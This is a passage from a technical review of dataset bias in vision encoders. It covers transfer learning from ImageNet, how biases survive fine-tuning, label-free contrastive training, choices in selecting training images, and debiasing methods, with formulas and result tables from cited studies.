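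The researchers suggest that the flowers used for training were unusually relevant to those used for testing. Overlap between classes makes flowers harder to tell apart, but it could then also help, because an encoder trained to separate some similar flowers has learned features useful for separating others. This explanation fits the results, but five datasets are too few to test it.

### Training classes that do harm

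Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, estimated the effect of each ImageNet class on later tasks. They trained 7,540 networks on random subsets of the classes and adapted each network to the new task. The influence of a training class $C$ on a new image $t$ is

$$\mathrm{Infl}[C\to t]=\mathbb{E}_S[f(t;S)\mid C\subset S]-\mathbb{E}_S[f(t;S)\mid C\not\subset S],$$

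where $f(t;S)$ is the probability that a network trained on the subset $S$ gives to the correct answer. If the average probability is 0.70 with the class and 0.75 without it, the influence is −0.05. Removing many classes at once is important because ImageNet has over 100 dog breeds, and removing just one would hardly change the features.

For CIFAR-10, the most helpful ImageNet classes included "tailed frog" and "sorrel horse", which match CIFAR-10's frogs and horses. "Bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle" were among the most harmful. Jain and colleagues then removed the most harmful classes, trained new encoders, and fitted only a new final layer for each task. The table shows the results for six of their eleven tasks.

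| New task | All ImageNet classes | Harmful classes removed | Relevant classes chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.16% | 83.64% | 75.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.37% | 61.46% | 55.21% |
| Pets | 83.41% | 87.59% | 87.16% |
| Cars | 39.55% | 40.59% | 21.71% |
| Food | 56.19% | 56.85% | 39.36% |
| Flowers | 82.92% | 82.89% | – |

Only three of the eleven tasks gained more than two points. Each figure is also the best result among runs that removed different numbers of classes, which makes small gains look more reliable than they are. The gain for pets, though, is several times larger than the variation between runs.

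Choosing relevant classes by hand usually worked badly, partly because it left far fewer images to train on. An encoder can also learn useful features from classes that seem unrelated to the new domain. For example, the "starfish" class helped with CIFAR-10 images of a similar shape, and "rapeseed" helped with yellow-green ones.

The same class can help one image and harm another. "Sorrel horse" was one of the most helpful classes for CIFAR-10 overall, but when Jain and colleagues removed it, the network more often recognized a dog that it had often mistaken for a horse. One would expect this kind of error if the dog's embedding fell in a neighbourhood that training had formed around brown horses.

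Training thousands of networks takes too much computation for routine use. *Selectivity Drives Productivity* (2023) calls the method "prohibitively slow" and proposes choosing training classes by matching them to the new task's labels, which takes less computation.

### What retraining can change

How much of the old similarity structure remains depends on how a developer uses the encoder. The developer can apply a $k$-NN classifier or a linear probe to frozen embeddings, or use full fine-tuning, which continues training the whole network on the new task.

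| Use of the encoder | Lighting dominates the distances | Two new classes have the same embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| $k$-NN on frozen embeddings | The problem remains | No separation |
| Linear probe | The probe can give lighting no weight, if the labelled images are varied enough | No separation |
| Full fine-tuning | Training can reduce the effect of lighting | Training can separate them, given enough images |

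The best encoder for nearest neighbours may not be the best for linear probing. *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication* (2026) compared self-supervised encoders on four datasets that had closely related classes and differed greatly from the training images. Some encoders had better $k$-NN or retrieval scores on certain datasets, including one of birds, but did not keep this advantage in linear probing. Continued self-supervised training on images from the new domain improved both kinds of score.

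Full fine-tuning can also be risky when there are few labelled images. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) used DINOv3 to find edited regions in photographs. With 5,123 training images, full fine-tuning of the small and base versions was unstable, with average F1 scores of only 0.221 and 0.110 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The paper suggests that training overwrote useful features. It contrasts this with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights and learns a restricted correction to them. Object recognition is quite a different task, so the number of images needed for stable training could differ too.

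### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also leave a bias in place because the new images never reveal it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a linear classifier. For an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ (0 or 1), the gradient of the usual logistic loss is

$$\nabla\ell_w(x_i,y_i)=(\sigma(w\cdot x_i)-y_i)\,x_i,$$

where $w$ holds the classifier's weights and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Each training step changes $w$ only by a multiple of $x_i$. If a pattern $v$ is at right angles to every new image, then $v\cdot x_i=0$, and $w\cdot v$ never changes. The classifier keeps whatever response to the pattern it had before. Deep networks are not linear, so the researchers tested several kinds of bias in them, mostly with ResNet-18.

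Salman and colleagues also tested an association that already existed in ImageNet. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to predict "chainlink fence" when a picture contains a chain-like pattern. The researchers adapted such a network to CIFAR-10, which has no fence class, and laid the pattern over all the CIFAR-10 test images. The network's predictions shifted heavily towards one class, whether they had retrained only the final layer or the whole network. The predictions of a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were spread almost evenly over the ten classes. The researchers found similar effects with a yellow circle, which ImageNet networks associate with tennis balls, and with several other target datasets.

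These tests measured how evenly the answers were spread, not how many were correct. Even so, the contrast with the network trained from scratch is good evidence that the skew came from ImageNet.

The researchers controlled the strength of a bias by adding a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures before training. They then adapted the networks to new tasks and counted how often adding the square turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The effect appeared in every target dataset but was weaker when the whole network was fine-tuned. In an additional test on CIFAR-10, architectures other than ResNet-18 seemed to resist it better when the whole network was fine-tuned.

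A balanced target set did not always remove the bias. When Salman and colleagues spread the yellow square evenly over the target classes, full fine-tuning removed its effect, but retraining only the final layer left some of it. They also trained a network to tell young faces from old ones in photographs of celebrities, using 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 old men. They then retrained it on 2,500 people from each group. Even when they retrained all its layers, the network remained more sensitive to gender than one that had started with balanced data.

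The difference may arise because the yellow square is unrelated to any class, so a network can ignore it without losing useful information. Visible signs of age and gender may involve some of the same features, such as hair, which could make the association between age and gender harder to undo.

An encoder can also keep its bias when the target set leaves out the unwanted feature. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from cats using pictures in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats. They then retrained it on 485 pictures of each animal, none of which included people. People in a picture still strongly affected the network's answers, as the linear argument would suggest, because the new pictures contained no examples of people to learn from.

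Other results on retraining are more encouraging. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that networks inherit biases, but relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data corrected them, often with almost no loss of performance. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports that networks pretrained on ImageNet inherit some reliance on where things appear in a picture. After fine-tuning, however, they relied on position slightly less than networks trained from scratch, so starting with a biased encoder can still reduce the total bias.

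In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested whether social bias in 29 CLIP encoders carries over to systems built on them. They joined the encoders to frozen language models and trained the combined systems to answer questions about pictures or write captions. In 28 correlation tests, no measure of bias in the encoders consistently predicted bias in the finished systems. The encoders' embedding spaces also became more alike during this training, which may explain the result. However, these tests would miss a bias that all 29 encoders passed on to the same degree, because a correlation can only detect differences between encoders.

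The new training set can also introduce its own bias. In *Target Domain Data induces Negative Transfer in Mixed Domain Training* (2023), networks learned some classes from pictures in the test style, such as paintings, and others only from another style, such as photographs. When tested on paintings of classes in the second group, the networks often labeled them as classes from the first. Style had become a shortcut because only the first group had training examples in the test style.

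### Current encoders

Encoders trained on very large collections now separate many classes that older encoders would have grouped together. Siméoni and colleagues fitted linear probes to the frozen embeddings of the largest DINOv3 encoder and tested them on twelve image collections. Accuracy averaged 93.0%, with 92.4% for bird species and 88.2% for types of aircraft. An encoder with a high average can still be weak in a particular domain. EVA-CLIP, a large caption-trained encoder, averaged 92.9% but scored only 81.6% on aircraft.

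These collections mostly show their subjects in ordinary surroundings. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested what happens when objects appear in unusual company. They measured how typical a pair of object classes is by its normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(c_i,c_j)=\frac{\log\left[p(c_i,c_j)/\big(p(c_i)\,p(c_j)\big)\right]}{-\log p(c_i,c_j)},$$

where $p(c_i)$ is the share of images containing class $c_i$, and $p(c_i,c_j)$ is the share containing both. The value is 1 if the two classes always appear together, 0 if they are unrelated, and approaches −1 as joint appearances become rarer. If 1% of images contain a toaster, 2% a microwave and 0.5% both, the pair is 25 times as common as chance would predict, and its NPMI is 0.61.

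For each kind of object, Gairola and colleagues compared COCO photographs where it appears with typical objects to photographs where it appears with atypical ones. All five families of current models they tested did worse on the atypical photographs. The gap ranged from 5.4 points for the object detector Co-DINO to 11.0 points for OpenCLIP. Larger models had smaller gaps, but more pretraining data did not reduce the gap.

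Photographs with unusual combinations of objects could also be harder for other reasons, such as smaller or partly hidden objects. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated 5,523 artificial scenes, which gave them more control over the layout, the number of objects and how typical the pairs were. Some scenes showed pairs that never occur together in COCO's training images. They also ran tests with people who did not know which scenes were typical, to check that flaws in the generated pictures did not explain the gaps.

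Misleading neighbours are also common in frozen embeddings. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) examined pairs of images from different classes whose embeddings had high cosine similarity, and found that the great majority shared an attribute that could act as a shortcut. A nearest-neighbour classifier would be most likely to make errors on these pairs.

### Pills in cluttered boxes

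Chu, Tarroni and Li (2026), in *Evaluating Few-Shot Pill Recognition Under Visual Domain Shift*, describe a case in which the training set's recording conditions mattered more than its number of classes. They trained one detector on CURE, which has 8,973 pictures of 196 kinds of pill, each photographed alone under controlled conditions. They trained another on MEDISEG, which has 8,262 pictures of only 32 kinds, often with several pills together in a pill organiser and sometimes with reflections or overlapping pills.

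Both detectors then learned five new kinds of pill from one, five or ten labelled examples of each. The researchers froze the main image network and retrained mostly the parts that locate and classify pills. The hardest test used 133 new pictures of heavily overlapping pills. In the table, "correct" is the share of detected pill regions given the right label, and "missed" is the share of pills the detector failed to find.

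| Examples per new pill | Correct, CURE | Correct, MEDISEG | Missed, CURE | Missed, MEDISEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1% | 40.6% | 81.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 37.2% | 62.5% | 46.5% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 55.8% | 74.0% | 34.2% | 21.0% |

The detector trained on realistic scenes did better throughout, although it had seen far fewer kinds of pill. More examples reduced its lead in correct labels from 27.5 points to 18.2. This agrees with the finding that training pictures should resemble those in the new task. Here, the two sets of pictures were alike mainly in how people had arranged and photographed the pills.

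Chu and colleagues also report that the CURE detector's accuracy with one example fell from 98.9% to 13.1% when the pills overlapped. This comparison exaggerates the effect of overlap, because the higher figure is an average over the last 500 steps of fine-tuning and so measures accuracy on pictures the detector was learning from.

MEDISEG's advantage may not come entirely from the frozen image features. In CURE, the box marking each pill covers the whole picture, while MEDISEG has a separate box around every pill. A detector trained on CURE is never trained to find one pill among several, which could account for many of the pills it misses. Retraining on CURE with tight boxes around the pills would help separate the effect of the annotations from that of the photographs.

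## Does training without class labels avoid the bias?

Training without class labels avoids the bias that comes from class boundaries. But people still choose the images and the augmentations, which are random changes to each image that the encoder is trained to ignore. Both choices affect which images the encoder treats as similar.

The argument for training without class labels is that it avoids two problems they cause. An encoder trained on ImageNet's classes has to separate "laptop" from "notebook", although the pictures show the same kind of object, and one trained on dog breeds and vehicles is never required to tell foxes from wolves.

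Unequal class sizes also seem to do less harm when training uses no labels. In *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021) trained MoCo, a widely used label-free method, on two sets of 118,000 ImageNet pictures, one with equal classes and one with a few common classes and many rare ones. On seven recognition tests, linear probes on the two encoders differed by at most 0.4 points, and the encoder trained on the unequal set scored slightly higher on six. Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 are also among the least sensitive to camera type and compression.

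### Where the choices enter

MoCo uses a contrastive objective, which treats every photograph as a class of its own. The program makes two randomly altered copies of a photograph, $x$ and $x^+$, called a positive pair. All other photographs, $x^-$, serve as negatives. If $f$ gives embeddings of length 1, so that their dot product is the cosine similarity, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{x^-}e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}}.$$

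The loss is low when the two copies are much more similar to each other than to any other photograph. The temperature $\tau$, which Van Gansbeke and colleagues set to 0.2, controls how strongly the closest negatives count. The augmentations, which usually include cropping, mirroring, blurring, and changing the colour or brightness, determine what $x^+$ looks like. The negatives come from the dataset.

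The six-picture example shows how much these choices matter. Encoder A gives little weight to lighting, while encoder B sorts pictures by lighting first. The table gives the loss for the daytime beagle picture with $\tau=0.2$.

| Second copy of the beagle | Negatives | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same light | Husky and truck, by day and at night | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Darkened to match the night picture | Husky and truck, by day and at night | 1.02 | 5.08 |
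| Same light | Husky and truck, by day only | 0.61 | 0.73 |

None of the three cases uses class labels. In the first row, training would favour encoder B, because lighting makes the daytime beagle easy to tell from the night pictures. Darkening one copy reverses the result, because B no longer matches the two copies of the photograph. Removing the night pictures from the dataset also reverses it, because lighting then doesn't separate the beagle from any other picture.

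The first row describes a shortcut that an encoder can learn without labels. Two copies of one photograph share its lighting, camera and compression, so the encoder can use these to match the copies unless an augmentation disturbs them. MoCo computes its loss after a small extra network, so the loss affects the final embedding a little less directly.

### Random crops and centred objects

Cropping relies on photographs of a single object. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, point out that most ImageNet pictures show one object near the centre, so two random crops, each covering 20% to 100% of the picture, will usually show parts of the same object. In a picture of a living room, however, one crop may show a couch and the other a dining table. The objective then trains the encoder to represent couches and tables similarly, which makes them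 harder to tell apart.

They tested this by training MoCo v2 on three sets of about the same size, then fitting linear classifiers to the frozen embeddings. The two Pascal columns give mean average precision, and the last column gives accuracy.

| Training pictures | Whole Pascal pictures | Single objects cut out of Pascal | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.4% | 71.9% | 33.6% |
| Objects cut out of COCO | 59.6% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
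| One tenth of ImageNet | 62.3% | 73.9% | 38.5% |

The encoder trained on scenes did best on whole pictures and worst on single objects. An encoder that barely separates couches from televisions can still score well on whole pictures if the two often appear together. But the encoder trained on cut-out objects may have done well on cut-out objects because they resembled its training images. Purushwalkam and Gupta tested this possibility with whole pictures that showed either a table or a chair. The encoder trained on cut-out objects was ahead by only 1.3 points, which weakly supports their explanation.

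Purushwalkam and Gupta also measured how steadily a network's units respond when an object changes. Compared with a network trained on ImageNet's labels, MoCo v2 scored higher for partly hidden objects (84.2 against 80.9 out of 100) but lower for changes of viewpoint (85.2 against 89.5). Cropping a photo of a chair can hide part of the chair but can't show it from behind. MoCo also scored lower when one example of a category replaced another, which makes sense because its training treats a second beagle as a negative. When they trained on video and added pairs that followed one region through time, the viewpoint score rose from 81.6 to 85.0, which is further evidence that the choice of positive pairs affects what the encoder ignores.

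Van Gansbeke and colleagues dispute the explanation based on crops. They found that two crops of the usual sizes almost always overlap. Geometry supports this finding. If crop areas are spread evenly between 20% and 100% of a square picture, two square crops can miss each other only when both cover less than about 31% of it, which is true of fewer than 2% of pairs. When they forced the crops to overlap less, performance on new tasks hardly changed.

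They also ran more tests comparing an encoder trained on COCO with one trained on an equally large subset of ImageNet. With linear probes, the ImageNet encoder scored 5.7 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 points higher on a pet dataset, both of which mostly show single objects. The COCO encoder scored 2.3 and 3.6 points higher on two scene datasets. After full fine-tuning on other tasks, such as outlining objects, the COCO encoder did at least as well as the ImageNet encoder.

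Their conclusion that scene images don't harm contrastive training is reasonable for fine-tuned networks. For frozen encoders, their results support a narrower version of Purushwalkam and Gupta's claim, that embeddings work best on pictures composed like the training pictures. The problem persists with newer methods. *Visual Pre-Training on Unlabeled Images using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that SimCLR and DINO, which both match crops, did significantly worse when trained on COCO scenes or kitchen videos.

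### How developers choose unlabelled images

Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that training without labels still involves human supervision. Photographers decide what to put in the centre of a picture, dataset makers decide which pictures to keep, and researchers decide which changes an encoder should ignore. For example, mirroring a picture is harmless for most objects but can reverse the meaning of a road sign.

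Lao reports that the share of papers with "unsupervised" in the title at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, fell from nearly 4% in 2021 to about 1% in 2025. Lao inspected all 287 such papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that a growing share relied on a network pretrained elsewhere, often from the DINO, CLIP or MoCo families. These findings suggest that any bias in a few popular encoders could affect a lot of later work, though they don't measure which images those encoders treat as similar.

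Other evidence is more direct. An image search for "tiger" returned mostly centred animals in typical poses, and many of the cups in another search had their handles on the right, though two searches can only illustrate the point. Lao also shows that adding object-centred training pictures raised the ImageNet accuracy of DINO models, while adding more general pictures lowered it. Lao attributes the drop to the training objective, which then enforces matches that are no longer valid. But ImageNet tests recognition of centred objects, so accuracy could have dropped because the training pictures resembled the test less. A test on scenes might have shown the opposite, as it did for Van Gansbeke and colleagues.

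How developers select training images is better evidence for Lao's argument. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a selection process modelled on DINOv2's. It starts with about 2 billion web images and a group of existing datasets, then uses embeddings from a DINOv2 encoder to retrieve web images that are close to those in the datasets. About 143 million of the final 161 million images came from this search. Most of the rest came directly from ImageNet-21k, whose makers had selected pictures to fit named classes. The images used to train the new encoder therefore depended partly on which images an existing encoder placed close together.

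According to *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025), DINOv2 and DINOv3 both used benchmark images as search queries, and their training repeated some benchmark images up to 100 times. The paper warns that this may make encoders fragile on unfamiliar kinds of data. Its alternative started from 2 billion web images, mostly products and pages of text, and sampled fewer of both. This avoids copying the benchmarks but still requires deciding what an encoder should see.

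Lao is right that these choices shape an encoder, but calling them "supervision" is less helpful, because choosing images only changes what the encoder has to learn from, without specifying which images belong together as labels do. Lao answers the objection that all learning involves human choices by saying that this is a reason to state them. The proposed checklist includes the image source, the filtering rules and the augmentations, all of which a user would need to know to predict which images an encoder will treat as similar.

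### A billion random photographs

One alternative is to train on uncurated images. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) trained encoders on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram photographs from outside the EU. They used SwAV, a method that needs no labels. The encoder sees one altered copy of a photograph and learns to predict which of thousands of learned reference points another altered copy will match.

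In one test, they took about 3,000 pictures of faces, found the most similar face (the nearest neighbour) to each in a second collection, and checked whether the two people had the same recorded gender. The table compares three versions of one network with 693 million parameters.

| Training | Match for women | Match for men | ObjectNet | ImageNet probe | Places probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 67.5% | 91.8% | 44.1% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
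| ImageNet without labels | 62.1% | 93.0% | 44.7% | 78.4% | 60.1% |
| Instagram without labels | 86.7% | 96.1% | 54.3% | 76.0% | 61.9% |

In this test, the choice of images mattered much more than the presence of labels. Training on ImageNet without its labels widened the gap between men and women from 24 points to 31, while switching to Instagram images reduced it to 9. For women with darker skin, the label-free ImageNet encoder found a match 50.3% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the Instagram encoder.

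The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random selection, though. The Instagram set was hundreds of times larger than ImageNet and probably had far more pictures of people, which would help with faces regardless of how the researchers chose the pictures. Size and variety also explain part of the improvement on ObjectNet, where the same network scored 50.0% after label-free training on the larger ImageNet-22k. (Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned all the networks on ImageNet before the ObjectNet test.) A 10-billion-parameter network reduced the gender gap to 2 points on the Instagram data, so network size also matters.

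"Uncurated" here means that the researchers didn't filter the pictures, but Instagram users had already decided what to photograph and share. The lower score on ImageNet and higher score on Places suggest that the random photographs favoured scenes over single objects, which is a different bias from ImageNet's.

### Naming the dataset without dataset labels

Encoders trained without class labels also retain information about which dataset an image came from. Liu and He trained a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, on YFCC, CC and DataComp together, without giving it the dataset names. A linear classifier trained on its frozen features then identified the source of new images with 78.4% accuracy, not far below the 82.9% achieved by a network of the same design trained directly for the task.

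A masked autoencoder trained only on ImageNet reached 76.2% accuracy at telling the three collections apart, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on training on these collections and isn't evidence that such training sorted the embedding space by dataset. General features are enough to distinguish the collections, whether through their content or through traces of image size. Training a network to reproduce missing pixels also encourages it to retain fine detail, so the result may not apply equally to encoders trained to match altered copies of an image.

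A probe can succeed even if images from the same dataset aren't neighbours, and the clusters that Saleknia and Sabokrou found in DINOv2's embeddings matched the datasets poorly. Liu and He's result shows only that leaving out dataset labels doesn't remove the information about which dataset an image came from.

### Training objective or training data

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 encoders, 30 of them trained with class labels, 14 with captions and 20 on images alone. For each encoder they made a table $K$ of the similarities between every pair of images in a dataset. They compared two encoders' tables by centred kernel alignment (CKA),

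$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,K')=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KK')}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{tr}(K'K')}},$$

after centring each table. This is the cosine between the two tables if each is written out as one long vector, so it is 1 when the encoders have the same similarity structure up to scale.

They then tested whether the pairs of encoders that are more similar on one dataset, such as flowers, are also more similar on another, such as satellite pictures. They computed CKA for every pair of encoders on each of 23 datasets and correlated the results between datasets. The average correlation was 0.76. It was highest among self-supervised encoders and lowest when they compared caption-trained encoders with label-trained ones. Network design and size mattered less than the training objective.

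Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie an encoder to particular categories, while label-free training produces features that suit more kinds of image. That would support leaving out labels, but 16 of the 20 self-supervised encoders had trained on ImageNet-1k and none of the caption-trained ones had, so shared training pictures could explain some of the agreement. Encoders could also agree with one another on every dataset and still be biased, for example if they all sorted pictures by lighting.

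Two results suggest that the data also matter. With a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours, encoders trained on ImageNet-21k were more consistent with one another than those trained on ImageNet-1k, whereas the overall structure showed the reverse. The researchers suggest that telling apart the larger collection's narrower classes requires finer detail, which dominates local similarity. They also compared four network designs trained with labels on either ImageNet or Places365, a scene collection. The encoders trained on scenes were noticeably more consistent, although the objective and designs were the same. The main comparison therefore shows that the objective matters among encoders trained on broad collections, but it doesn't establish that it matters more than the images.

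### Photographs, satellite images and cells

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, separated the two factors better by changing only the images. They trained the same DINOv3 network from scratch three times without labels, each time on 10 million images of a different kind: everyday photographs, satellite images and microscope images of cells.

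They compared the encoders with recordings of brain activity from people looking at ordinary photographs. For the main measure, the encoding score, they fitted a linear map from an encoder's features to the recorded activity, then correlated its predictions with the activity for new pictures. They used two other measures to test whether the order of the network's layers matched the positions of brain regions and the timing of their responses. Training on each type of image improved all three measures, but the encoder trained on human-centred photographs scored highest.

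Since the objective, the network and the number of images were the same, the type of image must have caused the differences. This is good evidence that training without labels doesn't lead to one universal set of features. The photographs that gave the best results were sampled from DINOv3's training set, which was itself selected, so the experiment doesn't test what happens without human choices.

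The scores are much weaker evidence about neighbourhoods. Like a linear probe, the fitted map can stretch or shrink any direction in the embedding space, so encoders A and B in the six-picture example would get almost the same encoding score. A low score can show that an encoder has lost a distinction, but not which of the remaining distinctions affect the distances most. The test also used only everyday photographs, so the satellite encoder could still have the best neighbourhoods for satellite images. A more direct test would count how often nearest neighbours share a class, using all three encoders on all three kinds of image.

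## Which methods reduce the bias, and at what cost?

A developer can reduce the effects of dataset bias before training by changing the images, during training by changing the objective or the augmentations, or after training by correcting the encoder's embeddings. The last option avoids training a new encoder. Most of these methods require the developer to know something in advance, such as which background or recording condition goes with which class.

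### Finding concepts that go with a class

In ImageNet, about 75% of the pictures labelled "leatherback sea turtle" show a beach and only 15% show the turtle under water. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) describes a way to find such patterns without labelling the beaches by hand. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of image patches. This network rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and many of the entries corresponded to things people can name, such as a shell or sand.

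For each class, the method sorts these concepts into three types. Target concepts identify the class. Context concepts appear with it but aren't needed to recognise it, and bias concepts are context concepts that are unusually strong in that class. To separate target from context, the method first hides the part of a picture that shows concept $c$, then hides everything else. If $P(y\mid x)$ is CLIP's similarity between picture $x$ and the name of class $y$, the concept's score is the average over the class's pictures of

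$$\frac12\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x\text{ without }c)}+\frac{P(y\mid x\text{ showing only }c)}{P(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Suppose a turtle picture has a similarity of 0.25, which falls to 0.20 with the shell hidden and 0.22 with only the shell visible. The shell scores 1.07. If the similarity is 0.24 with the sand hidden and 0.12 with only the sand visible, the sand scores 0.76. Concepts that score well above the class's average count as targets.

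A context concept counts as a bias if its average strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts. In turtle pictures, for example, this rule compares sand with other context concepts, not with sand in pictures of other classes. A concept that is common in every class, such as daylight, could pass without being a shortcut, so a user would still have to compare classes.

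Choi and Lim tested whether the concepts could retrieve pictures containing a known bias. On two benchmarks, all of the top ten pictures were correct, as with the best earlier methods. On NICO++, a harder benchmark, 73% to 74% were correct, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method.

The method needs class labels and depends on what CLIP represents, and CLIP recognised textures and facial emotions less reliably than objects. The method also uses CLIP to select the concepts that identify a class, so if CLIP recognises turtles partly by the beach, it may select the beach too.

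### Resampling

Once the condition of every picture is known, the simplest remedy is to choose pictures so that class and condition are independent. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 dogs and 20 of the 100 trucks were in bright pictures. Keeping 20 pictures of each combination removes the link between class and brightness but discards 120 of the 200 pictures. When Wang and colleagues balanced gender in COCO, they discarded almost three quarters of the training pictures.

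Weighting the pictures wastes less. Each common combination gets a weight of 50/80 = 0.625 and each rare one 50/20 = 2.5. A standard estimate of how many equally weighted pictures would be as informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{200^2}{160\times0.625^2+40\times2.5^2}=128.$$

But the 40 rare pictures now have half the total weight, which makes it easier for a network to memorise them.

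Stojnić and colleagues weakened the link between topics and camera settings by resampling captioned web images, which tended to reduce interference from recording conditions. But they could only use images whose files still held the settings, a small part of the full collection. Resampling also can't help when a combination of topic and recording conditions is missing from the data, such as dogs at night.

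### Editing the pictures

Image-editing models can create the missing combinations. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) first use a vision-language model to list keywords for every training picture. For each class, they exclude the class name itself, keep the keywords that make the class more likely, and choose the one with the highest mutual information, which measures how much a keyword reduces uncertainty about the class.

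Suppose a dataset has 100 young and 100 old faces, and the keyword "woman" appears for 90 of the young faces and 10 of the old ones. Knowing whether this keyword appears gives 0.53 bits of information about age on average. If "snow" appears for only one face, a young one, it makes "young" certain for that picture but gives just 0.005 bits on average over the whole set.

An editing model then makes two new versions of each picture. For example, it turns a picture of a young woman into one of a young man, labelled "young", and one of an old woman, labelled "old". Seo and colleagues trained new classifiers on the original and edited pictures together. In the hardest test, every original training picture fitted the biased pattern.

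| Class and linked attribute | Breaks the pattern, before | Breaks the pattern, after | Fits the pattern, before | Fits the pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour | 0.6% | 91.3% | 99.96% | 96.6% |
| Age and gender | 38.0% | 62.5% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Cat or dog and fur colour | 20.0% | 59.0% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Type of bird and background | 21.7% | 58.3% | 95.1% | 91.5% |

The gains are large, and most remained when the researchers cut the new training set to the size of the original. Editing worked better than generating new pictures from captions. For age and gender, training on generated pictures lowered the average accuracy of the two groups from 68.6% to 62.0%, probably because the generated pictures differed from the originals in other ways.

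On web pictures of doctors and nurses, the benefit was smaller. Accuracy rose from 44.0% to 53.1% on pictures that broke the gender pattern, but fell from 92.4% to 88.3% on those that fitted it. The method also takes a lot of computation. It needs about 50 GB of graphics memory and two edits per training picture, which would mean more than 2.5 million edits for ImageNet.

The edits may introduce a new shortcut. In the fully biased sets, every original picture fits the pattern and every successfully edited one breaks it. If editing leaves a detectable trace, a network could learn that women are young in pictures without the trace and old in pictures with it. It would still fail on a real photograph of an old woman. The improvements on real photographs show that the networks learned more than this shortcut, but the shortcut could explain part of the remaining gap. Seo and colleagues tested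 only classification accuracy, so the effect on which images an encoder treats as similar is unknown.

### Changing the training objective

Early work tried to learn what several biased datasets have in common. In 2012, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues proposed in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* to give each dataset $i$ its own classifier weights,

$$w_i=w+\Delta_i,$$

where $w$ is common to all datasets and $\Delta_i$ represents the bias of one. Training required $w$ to classify pictures from every dataset, required $w_i$ to classify those from dataset $i$, and penalised large values of $\Delta_i$. For a new dataset, they used $w$ alone.

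The test covered five kinds of object in four datasets, with one dataset at a time left out of training. On the unseen dataset, the shared weights had an average precision 2.8 points higher than an ordinary classifier trained on the other three. But they did worse on cars in PASCAL VOC when all four datasets were used in training, scoring 55.8%, compared with 59.0% for an ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures and 65.0% for one trained only on PASCAL. The features were fixed and hand-designed, so the method changed the classifier but not how similar the images' features were.

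Fang and colleagues (2013), in *Unbiased Metric Learning*, trained a distance measure so that each picture's neighbours would include pictures of the same class from both its own dataset and others. They produced several candidate measures and kept the one that worked best on web pictures found by searching for the class names. The method significantly improved classification across four datasets. Its final step relies on search results being less biased than the datasets, which isn't guaranteed because keyword searches also introduce selection bias.

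Both methods require datasets with classes in common and a label showing which dataset each picture came from. Like dataset classification, they can't detect a bias that all the datasets share.

Rippel and colleagues addressed the neighbourhoods that labels impose. Their method, Magnet Loss, divides each class into several clusters and recomputes the clusters as training changes the embeddings. For an embedding $r$ in a cluster with centre $\mu(r)$, the loss is

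$$\max\left(0,\;\alpha+\frac{\lVert r-\mu(r)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sum_{\mu'}e^{-\lVert r-\mu'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\mu'$ runs over the centres of clusters from other classes, $\sigma^2$ is the average spread around the centres and $\alpha$ sets the required separation. Other clusters of the same class don't appear in the formula, so training doesn't pull them together.

Compared with ordinary class-label training, the error fell from 26.6% to 24.9% for dog breeds, from 11.2% to 8.6% for flowers and from 11.3% to 10.6% for pets. On a set of 90 ImageNet classes, it rose from 14.1% to 15.9%. The best settings for dogs and flowers used only one cluster per class, so the gains there can't come from splitting classes into several clusters.

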